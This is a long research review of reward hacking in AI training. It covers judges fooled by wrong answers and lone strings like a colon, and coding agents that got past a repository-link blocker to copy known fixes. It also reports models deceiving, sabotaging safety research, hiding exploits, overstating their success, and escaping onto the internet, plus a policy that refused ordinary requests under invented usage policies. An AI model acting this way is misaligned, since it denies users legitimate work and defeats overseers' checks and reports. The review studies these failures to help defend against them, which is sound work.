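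The accepted mistakes look ordinary. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly works out 5, 8 and 28 but adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B Qwen judge accepts the result. Of 220 accepted wrong answers that Wang examined, 127 began to go wrong with a planning error, such as a missing step, and 54 with an arithmetic error. The accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than the rejected ones, so the policies had not simply learned to write more.

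Policies tended to fool judges with higher AUCs less deeply. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the hacking depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). This is weaker evidence than the interval suggests, because the combinations share judges and policies and so are not independent. Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less deeply, but size did not predict depth well across families. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, although their AUCs differed by less than 0.06.

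Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports the same pattern when a model trains against its own judgments. On GSM8K, with the policy's step-by-step reasoning suppressed, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at 0.20. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other families and judges with up to 14 billion parameters. When three judges from different families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Wang found less transfer. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled a 3B Llama judge, and those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges transferred to it only partly.

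Zhou also points out that the gap between the pass rate and the accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. A policy that answers 97% of problems correctly can inflate its pass rate by at most 3 percentage points, while one that answers 20% correctly can inflate it by up to 80.

### Strings that pass without an answer

A policy can fool a judge even when the judge is shown the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The judge, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, accepted them even though it had been given the reference answer.

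The team then tested ten such strings, including a single colon and a blank space, on a dozen judges and five sets of questions. On average, the 72B judge accepted them 67% of the time, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Individual strings were accepted much more often. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 54% of the GSM8K problems.

Larger judges were not consistently safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low false-positive rates and judged well, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 72B model agreed with human graders on ordinary answers more often than the 7B model did, but accepted the empty strings about five times as often. Letting the judge reason first and vote five times lowered the 72B model's average false-positive rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7B model's from 13% to 40%.

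These strings are now easy to test for, and judges have changed since 2025. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two Qwen judges released in 2026 on 14 families of such strings. One judge, with 35 billion parameters, accepted a lone opening brace on 85% of problems but almost no other string. The other, a later release with 27 billion parameters, accepted each string on at most 1.5% of problems.

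### Which flaw the policy finds first

A list of a judge's flaws does not tell a developer which ones will matter, because training can only reinforce what the policy happens to write. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine two measurements taken before training. The first is the policy's *propensity* $\hat p$, the share of its responses that follow a given pattern. The other is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. With $N$ responses per training step, their product gives the pattern's *exposure*, the number of rewards it can expect to collect in each step:

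$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot\hat p\cdot\text{FPR}$$

In one run, the policy wrote 256 responses per step. In 2.13% of them it claimed that its "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted 61% of these claims, which gives $256\times0.0213\times0.61=3.33$ rewarded responses per step. In another 0.59%, the policy declared the answer correct and promised a proof from unnamed theorems. The judge accepted 90% of these, but they were so rare that they earned only about 1.4 rewards per step. Ranking the two tactics by exposure, the number of rewarded responses per step, would predict that the policy exploits the "advanced algorithms" claim first, while ranking them by false-positive rate would predict the promised proof. The policy exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim first, starting at step 60. The forecast was step 82, with a range of 44 to 153.

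The main experiment consisted of 36 runs with seven judges, and the policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest propensity in only 2. The researchers also repeated four runs while automatically rejecting one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit next in three of them.

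In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over, and those that did take over had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. Takeover time was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with twice the exposure took over in about half the time. The threshold probably depends partly on the length of the runs, since a rarer pattern might take over if training continued past the 300 steps used here.

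Exposure predicts only the first flaw. In six runs, another pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. A pattern has an advantage early in training if the policy already writes it often. Once that pattern appears in most responses, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still score above the average.

All of this happened on hard problems, which the policy initially solved about 17% of the time. On easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time, no pattern took over, even with exposures as high as 9.4. This is because GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems, so an accepted trick received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two thirds of the responses to easy problems, so the same trick received an advantage of only 0.7 to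 0.8.

A trick also has to do better than the policy's average response if it is to gain anything overall. Per response, its expected advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where $q$ is the share of all responses that the judge accepts. For a trick that works 61% of the time, this is about 0.98 on hard problems with $q=0.21$. On easy problems with $q=0.64$ it is slightly negative, so training makes the trick less common. Honest work pays better there. This is awkward for developers, who want to train on problems that the policy cannot yet solve reliably.

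Before fine-tuning to plant the patterns, the policy wrote one of the 14 kinds in only 19 of 174,760 responses, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even with a judge that accepts them all. To produce hacking, the researchers therefore planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning, where they made up about a quarter of the examples. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no hacking in 300 steps. Six further runs with only two planted patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples, also followed the forecasts. The experiment therefore supports exposure for ranking known flaws, but it does not show how often an ordinary policy would find them. If the timing formula held far outside the range in which the team fitted it, an exposure of 0.03 would take about 10,000 steps to matter.

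It also shows that a judge that grades ordinary answers more accurately can still be exploited more often. A small DeepSeek model given extra training as a verifier scored 0.979 on the policy's own answers, while the original model scored 0.933. Yet the policy exploited the further-trained judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The extra training had improved the judge's grading of real attempts but also made it more likely to accept empty strings.

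### Biases in rubric judges

Judges that score open-ended answers with rubrics have subtler weaknesses, such as favoring certain phrases. Besides the self-praise bonus, Wang and colleagues planted bonuses for specific words, a fixed format and blessing phrases, one at a time, to see when the policy would find each one. They tested all four biases on the medical questions and on a set of instruction-following tasks.

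In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The researchers explain much of this spread with an odds ratio measured during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer shows the rewarded habit, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the habit is more common in successful answers.

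| Task | Habit that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the policy took longer to find a bias when the habit it rewarded went with worse answers. Training reinforces whole answers, so a habit that accompanies good answers spreads even without the bonus. By the time the policy is good at the task, it uses the habit often, and the bonus then reinforces the habit further. Exposure fits this explanation, since more frequent habits collect more rewards. Low exposure may also account for the two settings without hacking, where the researchers suspect that the policy hardly ever produced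 the habit.

Once a hacking habit began, its frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even when asked directly. A more capable model would presumably produce such a format more reliably, so this difficulty may slow hacking less as policies improve.

The team also built an AI agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares answers from early and late in training, proposes what may have changed, measures how common the change is, and narrows down the step where the change began. Over the six hacked runs, the best version's estimate of that step was off by 20 steps on average. General coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps, and simpler monitors that looked at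 each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

That is a promising result for a hard problem, since a single flattering answer looks harmless and the hacking is visible only in the trend. But each run contained one planted bias, and the comparison covers only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate. A real judge has many overlapping biases, and a genuine improvement in style could look much like a hack.

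### When the evaluator is fooled too

When there is no answer key, researchers usually check a policy with a stronger judge than the one that trained it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that this check can also fail. They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, and then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against those judges for up to 1,200 steps. The prompts were general instructions with no single right answer.

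Some judges gave a score immediately, and policies trained against them followed the familiar curve, with the training judge's score climbing towards the maximum while the gold judge's score peaked and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the fall, but every one of these policies had severely hacked its judge by the end of training.

Other judges were trained to reason before scoring, using examples of the gold judge's own reasoning. The gold judge's scores for policies trained against them kept rising, with a sharp increase after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to score well by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding a note saying that the refusal was correct. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on good habits,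 it replied that the platform did not allow it to write text.

The gold judge gave these refusals high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The policy also won about 90% of the creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with another model's. This placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3.

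A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training did little to predict the outcome. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14B judge that scored immediately but had a detailed rubric reached 89.7, and the policy still hacked it in the usual way. A 4B reasoning judge reached only 85.9 and produced the policy that fooled everyone. Judges that wrote about 40 tokens of reasoning before scoring led to policies that the gold judge rated lower than those trained with judges that wrote 200 or 1,000. But the gold judge can itself be deceived, so it is hard to say how much of that difference was real quality.

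This weakens any experiment that uses a stronger model's scores as ground truth, including the design Gao and colleagues introduced. A rising gold score could come from better answers or from a trick that works on both judges. The arithmetic experiments avoid this problem because a program can check the answers.

### A weak judge, or one weaker than the policy?

Kenton and colleagues argue that reward hacking depends on how much more capable the policy is than its judge. If so, the outlook for RLAIF is poor, because each new policy would eventually surpass the previous model that judges it. But if the judge's own accuracy matters more, developers can reduce hacking by improving the judge, however strong the policy is.

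The DeepMind team's evidence fits both explanations. When they weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the policy hacked it faster. This change both made the judge less accurate and widened the gap between judge and policy.

Haosen Wang tried to separate the two explanations by comparing pairs for which they imply different results. The 3B Qwen judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy, both in size and in measured skill. If this gap determines how quickly a policy learns to fool its judge, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool. But hacking depth passed one half after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and about 90 with the 7B judge. Another pair chosen in advance showed the same pattern, with 19 steps against 37.

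Other results also suggest that a policy does not need to be stronger than its judge. Producing the colon that a 72B judge accepted took no skill, and the 8B Llama policy fooled two much more capable models. A policy only needs to find one kind of answer that the judge gets wrong.

The gap between policy and judge may still matter. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not statistically separate its effect from that of the judge's accuracy. In 11 of them, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The one smaller judge, a 0.6B model paired with the 1.5B policy, showed no sign of a gap effect, but it solved the problems almost as well as the policy did and came from a different model family. The design therefore barely tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy clearly outperforms its judge.

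The two explanations also overlap, because a judge's accuracy depends on which policy's answers it is judging. Wang tested four judges on both policies, and all four were worse at telling right from wrong in the larger policy's answers. The AUC of the 1.5B Qwen judge, for example, fell from 0.740 to 0.677. A stronger policy's mistakes are presumably harder to spot. The larger policy did not fool these judges consistently sooner, perhaps because it could also get more reward by answering correctly. Still, a judge that is accurate enough at first may become inaccurate as the policy improves, so a developer would have to keep measuring its accuracy on the policy's latest answers.

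These experiments also don't show how fast hacking would proceed in frontier models. The policies had at most 8 billion parameters, and the arithmetic runs lasted only a few hundred steps. More capable policies might find flaws that small ones miss, as Gao and colleagues warned. They might also learn the real task faster, which would reduce the advantage of tricks. In the DeepMind experiment, which used much stronger models and harder mathematics, accuracy rose before hacking lowered it.

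Mathematics also makes the damage unusually easy to see. An answer of 31 instead of 41 is wrong however well the policy presents it, and a program can count every mistake. A research report can become more persuasive and slightly better organised while becoming less accurate, and people may disagree about whether it has improved. Judges could be easier to fool on such work because they cannot check it by calculation, or a detailed rubric could specify enough of what matters to prevent this. The arithmetic experiments do not show which is true.

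## What reward hacking does to frontier models

Frontier developers encounter reward hacking during training, but nearly all the cases they have described involve automatic tests, not AI judges. NIST, the US standards institute, links the problem to the growing use of reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development. Although we can't infer from the developers' cases how quickly a production judge would fail, they show how policies far more capable than those in the small experiments look for weaknesses, and what else a policy learns after finding one.

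### Hacks found during training

Coding agents often train on old bugs from public software projects. The agent gets a copy of the project that still contains the bug, and the project's tests check whether the agent's fix works. But the original fix is also public, so an agent that finds it can pass the tests without solving the problem itself.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes reward hacking during the training of an 80-billion-parameter coding model by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team had already removed the links, branches and tags that could expose later versions of the code, which is a standard precaution. Later in training, agents began reconnecting their local copy to GitHub or downloading the project's history by other means. Agents need the network to install packages and read documentation, so cutting it off was not practical. The team instead blocked any command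 that contained both a repository link and a network keyword such as "git" or "curl", and set up an automatic message to the agent identifying the prohibited action.

The report plots scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of bug repair, during training with and without this blocker. As the unblocked agents became more capable, they learned to retrieve the true fix with various git commands, so a rising score no longer meant better repairs. The team inspected rollouts by hand and found that, with the blocker in place, the hacking had effectively stopped. The average number of turns these agents took on a task grew from 50 to 130, which the team interprets as an emerging ability to do long tasks.

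A rule like this only covers the methods its designers thought of. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an agent that looked for a more recent fix to pytest, a Python testing tool, by installing a published version of the package and reading its source code. The install command contains no repository link, so Qwen's blocker would have let it through. Xiaomi responded by adding alignment examples to the data it used before reinforcement learning, screening its training environments for exploits, and auditing runs in progress.

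Some hacks work without network access. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding model that the company built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. To create training tasks, Cursor has an agent delete one feature from a working program. The model must then reimplement the feature, and the program's existing tests check the result. In one task, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out the file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface.

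Both count as hacks because Cursor wanted the model to learn to write the feature, and recovering traces of the old one teaches a different skill, even if a programmer might be praised for such resourcefulness at work. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and says that creating tasks at this scale can lead to unexpected hacking. It found these examples with AI monitoring tools.

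All of these coding agents gamed automatic tests. The clearest production case of a policy gaming a learned scorer is ChatGPT, several versions of which kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in early 2026. According to OpenAI's explanation, as recounted by Rogero, a reward model built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored answers that mentioned mischievous creatures above similar answers that did not. The policy learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of its answers to fine-tune later models.

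This resembles the experiments in which researchers planted a bias in a rubric judge, but nobody planted this one. It did little harm, but it got past a leading developer's checks and reached the public. A goblin is also unusually easy to notice. If a reward model slightly favored overconfident explanations, the same process could spread them through a model's answers, and users would find it harder to identify what had changed.

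### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Cheating on coding tests can make a model's scores overstate its coding ability. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a more serious effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained model several ways to cheat on programming tests, mainly by training it further on synthetic documents that described the tricks. One trick was to end the test program early with the exit code that signals success. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks on which the tricks worked.

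The model learned to hack the tests, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its behavior worsened on a range of other evaluations, although training had not rewarded this. Rogero lists deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research among the results. In one evaluation, the researchers asked the model to help with the code for a safety research project, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

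Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid and colleagues think it comes from associations the model learned in pretraining, where text about cheating often appears alongside other bad conduct. Training that reinforces cheating then also strengthens the bad conduct associated with it. An Anthropic study from August 2026 again found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

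The 2025 team then tried to repair the model with ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misaligned behavior disappeared from chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic ones, in which the model carries out a task with tools. Testing the model only in conversation would therefore have missed the remaining misalignment.

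*Inoculation prompting* worked better. During training, the developer adds an instruction that says the shortcut is allowed. The policy still takes the shortcut and earns the reward, but it is now following its instructions, so training no longer reinforces cheating as disobedience. MacDiarmid and colleagues then tested the model without the instruction and found 75% to 90% less misalignment. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

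Inoculation limits the side effects of hacking but doesn't stop the hacking. A policy that has permission to exit the test early still gets its reward without learning to program, so the compute spent on those rollouts is wasted even if the developer can still trust the model.

Dubiński and colleagues found further limits in experiments with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 distinctively formatted ones that gave biographical details matching Adolf Hitler's. The resulting model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. The researchers then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten models trained this way made the claim in at most 1% of answers when tested without a system prompt, but nearly every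 time when the training prompt was restored.

Other prompts could also bring the persona back, including an instruction to be funny when roleplaying and an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character, the opposite of the original instruction. Inoculation had tied the bad behavior to a context whose boundaries were hard to predict.

The two other remedies they tried, diluting the bad data with good data and training on good data afterwards, left similar traces of misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

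These experiments didn't include reinforcement learning (RL), and the gap seems to narrow as the set-up gets closer to RL. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under its inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time after learning from another model's outputs, but 11.6% after learning from its own, as a policy does in RL. Written reasoning also cut the rate for a DeepSeek model from 18.4% to 3.1%, though part of that drop came from the format of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that reward hacking is easier to inoculate against than writing insecure code or playing Hitler, because the model associates it less strongly with malice.

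Anthropic's figures may therefore hold up well in its own training. But they come from tests without the inoculation prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues found most of the remaining misalignment when they tested with that prompt or a similar one. Developers who rely on the method should test with such prompts too.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Someone reading the code can, at least in principle, spot cheating. Reward-seeking is harder to detect because it usually looks like good work. Højmark and colleagues measured it by changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and checking whether its behavior changed to match.

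The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of synthetic memos, articles and manuals that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. They did not state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognize this as a test. The documents described what each party wanted and never showed an AI complying. The first preferences were trivial points of Python style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a one-line "comprehension".

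If a model started writing comprehensions after reading that the grader liked them, it might have inferred that users liked them too. The researchers therefore set the grader against a second party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and the leadership preferred loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

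$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $p$ is how often the first copy writes comprehensions, $q$ is how often the second copy does, and each term is the logit of a rate. A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. The logit scale keeps the effect visible even when a feature is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The measure identified the right party in nearly every comparison. It was least reliable for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations.

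They then applied it to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies to cover every feature and pair of parties. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader over each of users, leadership and EU law (the control) grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Preferences between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed on the other two.

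Another experiment concerned honesty rather than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference on the logit scale |
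|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents. Documents saying that the grader wanted the task finished barely changed its behavior, while documents saying that the grader wanted honesty made it mostly honest. This is encouraging in one way, since the model could clearly keep a promise. But its honesty depended on what it thought would earn reward, even when it acknowledged in its reasoning that the developer wanted something else.

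Training that rewards hacking strengthens a model's tendency to follow the grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to rewrite the unit tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference between loops and comprehensions then rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Neither model had learned anything about comprehensions from its hacks, so both had presumably learned something more general than how to edit test files.

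The o3 result comes from one run of one model family, tested mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that released models get. Højmark and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for the change.

The paper also cites Anthropic's reports on newer models, which describe similar findings. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented easily hacked environments differently from secure ones, and this difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

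### How often released models cheat

METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, reported in June 2025 that o3 reward hacked in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks but in less than 1% of its runs on a broader set of software tasks. The model could usually see the scoring code in the research tasks. METR also tried telling a model not to cheat, and Rogero reproduces the results. The model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when told "Please do not cheat" and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer intended. The most successful wordings lowered the rate to 70%.

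Newer models have not done obviously better on METR's tests. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret test suite.

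The UK AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking exercises in July 2026 and caught all of them cheating, mostly by searching for published answers or attacking systems outside the exercise. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rate for each model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a similar audit of 22 models by the security company Dreadnode.

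| Evaluator and date | Models and task | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | o3, AI research tasks | Runs with a hack | about 30% |
| METR, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, MirrorCode | Attempts that included a try at hacking | about 80% |
| Cursor, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | Successful solutions that copied a known fix | 63% |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber tasks | Runs with a try at cheating | 14.1%, 11.4%, 12.6% |
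| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos Preview, cyber tasks | Runs with a try at cheating | 9.1%, 7.8% |
| Dreadnode, July 2026 | 22 models, cyber tasks | Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% |

These figures don't form a trend because they measure different things, and models tend to cheat more when a task has a visible scorer or an answer on the internet. The British tests come closest to a comparison over time because they ran three successive OpenAI models on the same exercises, with 475 runs each, but the differences between those models are small enough to be chance.

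More capable models do not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. Cursor found that they cheated more, except among GPT models. On the ImpossibleBench benchmark they also cheated more, except among Claude models, while on SpecBench they hacked less. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that allowed them to skip checks or tamper with the evaluation, and at least one Claude model never did either. Rogero notes that models that behave well on Thaman's standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions. A low hacking rate may therefore mean only that the tasks were easy enough for the model to do honestly.

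In all these tests, the models gamed an automatic check or broke the rules of an exercise. No comparable series of tests measures how often frontier models fool AI judges. Models also cheat outside tests. The research group Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for models that exaggerated their success or weakened the review of their work. It found high rates of both and judged the behavior severe in nearly 2% of the transcripts.

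The most favorable numbers for the newest models appeared in December 2026. On December 6, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered, under the line "The end of reward hacking?", a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The report, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, is by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security and safety. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated while doing ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios.

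GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA. xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, were among the worst, as were several models with downloadable weights, including Moonshot's.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. This definition is broader than gaming a training reward and closer to what a customer would worry about. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

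The average doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. Since every scenario counts equally, GPT-6.2 Astra could have reached 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. The published comparison is also with rivals' models, so it doesn't measure how much any one developer has improved. Google's results do suggest improvement, since two of its November models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, scored 18.6% and 8.0%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Flash models are a cheaper line and may differ in other ways.

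### Less cheating, or better test behavior?

The low rates could mean that some developers have trained their models to do the task they are given. They could also mean that those models have learned that evaluators now check for cheating.

Decent evidence suggests that the improvement is real. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers could not have trained on them directly. Models of roughly similar ability also differ enormously, which suggests that developers' choices matter. In July, the UK institute similarly attributed much of the cheating it saw to specific training techniques, including alignment training.

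A model can recognize that it is being tested even when the scenarios are private. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 interpreted a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. This looked like the right behavior, but the model chose it because it suspected that someone was checking.

Results from other settings also suggest that the low rates are fragile. Kouremetis found that the harshest of three prompts, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, so the prompt had partly steered models away from particular kinds of cheating.

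Agents also cheat more when they see other agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat pass an automated check. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that rarely cheats when tested alone could therefore cheat much more often in a large team, and developers increasingly use their models in such teams.

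The most awkward comparison is within the GPT-6 family. In September 2026, the UK's AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* that the model attacked out-of-bounds targets in simulated cyber evaluations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such actions, and it did not describe the behavior as reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two months later and had the best score on Gray Swan's list. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in between, or the two tests may measure different things.

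The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models probably cheat less on everyday tasks, and users benefit from that whatever the cause. But a cheating rate can't show whether training has changed what the models aim at. A better test would apply Højmark and colleagues' method to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 and check whether the model still behaves well when its beliefs about its grader change.

Whether a model's goal is to do the task or to get the grader's approval also affects how far developers can scale reinforcement learning. A model with the first goal is less likely to exploit a flaw in the next training environment. Both kinds of model could score 0.8% on a public benchmark and then behave very differently in a long training run against an AI judge.

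### Whether hacking has stopped a run or a release

Qwen, Xiaomi and Cursor all found reward hacks during training, changed their environments or monitoring, and finished their models. The hacking created extra engineering work and presumably wasted some compute, but none of them reports that it ended a run.

In a much more alarming case, recounted by Rogero, OpenAI models in training spent more than two months in 2026 exploiting an internal software management system. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later had administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, then revoked the models' access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks.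 They were apparently looking for answers to the tests they had been set, so this case also began with automatic grading.

The best-known delay is that of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. Neither article gives reward hacking as the cause. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that reward hacking can lead to deception, but deception can have other causes, and OpenAI has not said publicly what went wrong in the model's training.

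The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. But OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. If reward hacking contributes to the behavior those requirements screen out, it could limit how often a developer releases models well before it limits how long training remains useful.

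## What more reinforcement learning compute returns

With an unhackable reward, a developer would still have to decide whether more training was worth the cost. That depends on how fast performance rises with compute and on RL's current share of the training cost. Nearly all the evidence comes from RLVR, where a program checks the answers, so it shows roughly what a developer could expect from an AI judge that never made mistakes.

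### Why rollouts are expensive

In pre-training, the text already exists, so the chips can process all the tokens of a passage at once. In RL, the policy must first generate its rollouts one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory and does comparatively little arithmetic with them, so its arithmetic units often sit idle waiting for data. Generating many rollouts in parallel reduces this idle time, but rollouts differ in length, and if the update needs a complete batch, some chips are idle until the longest rollout ends.

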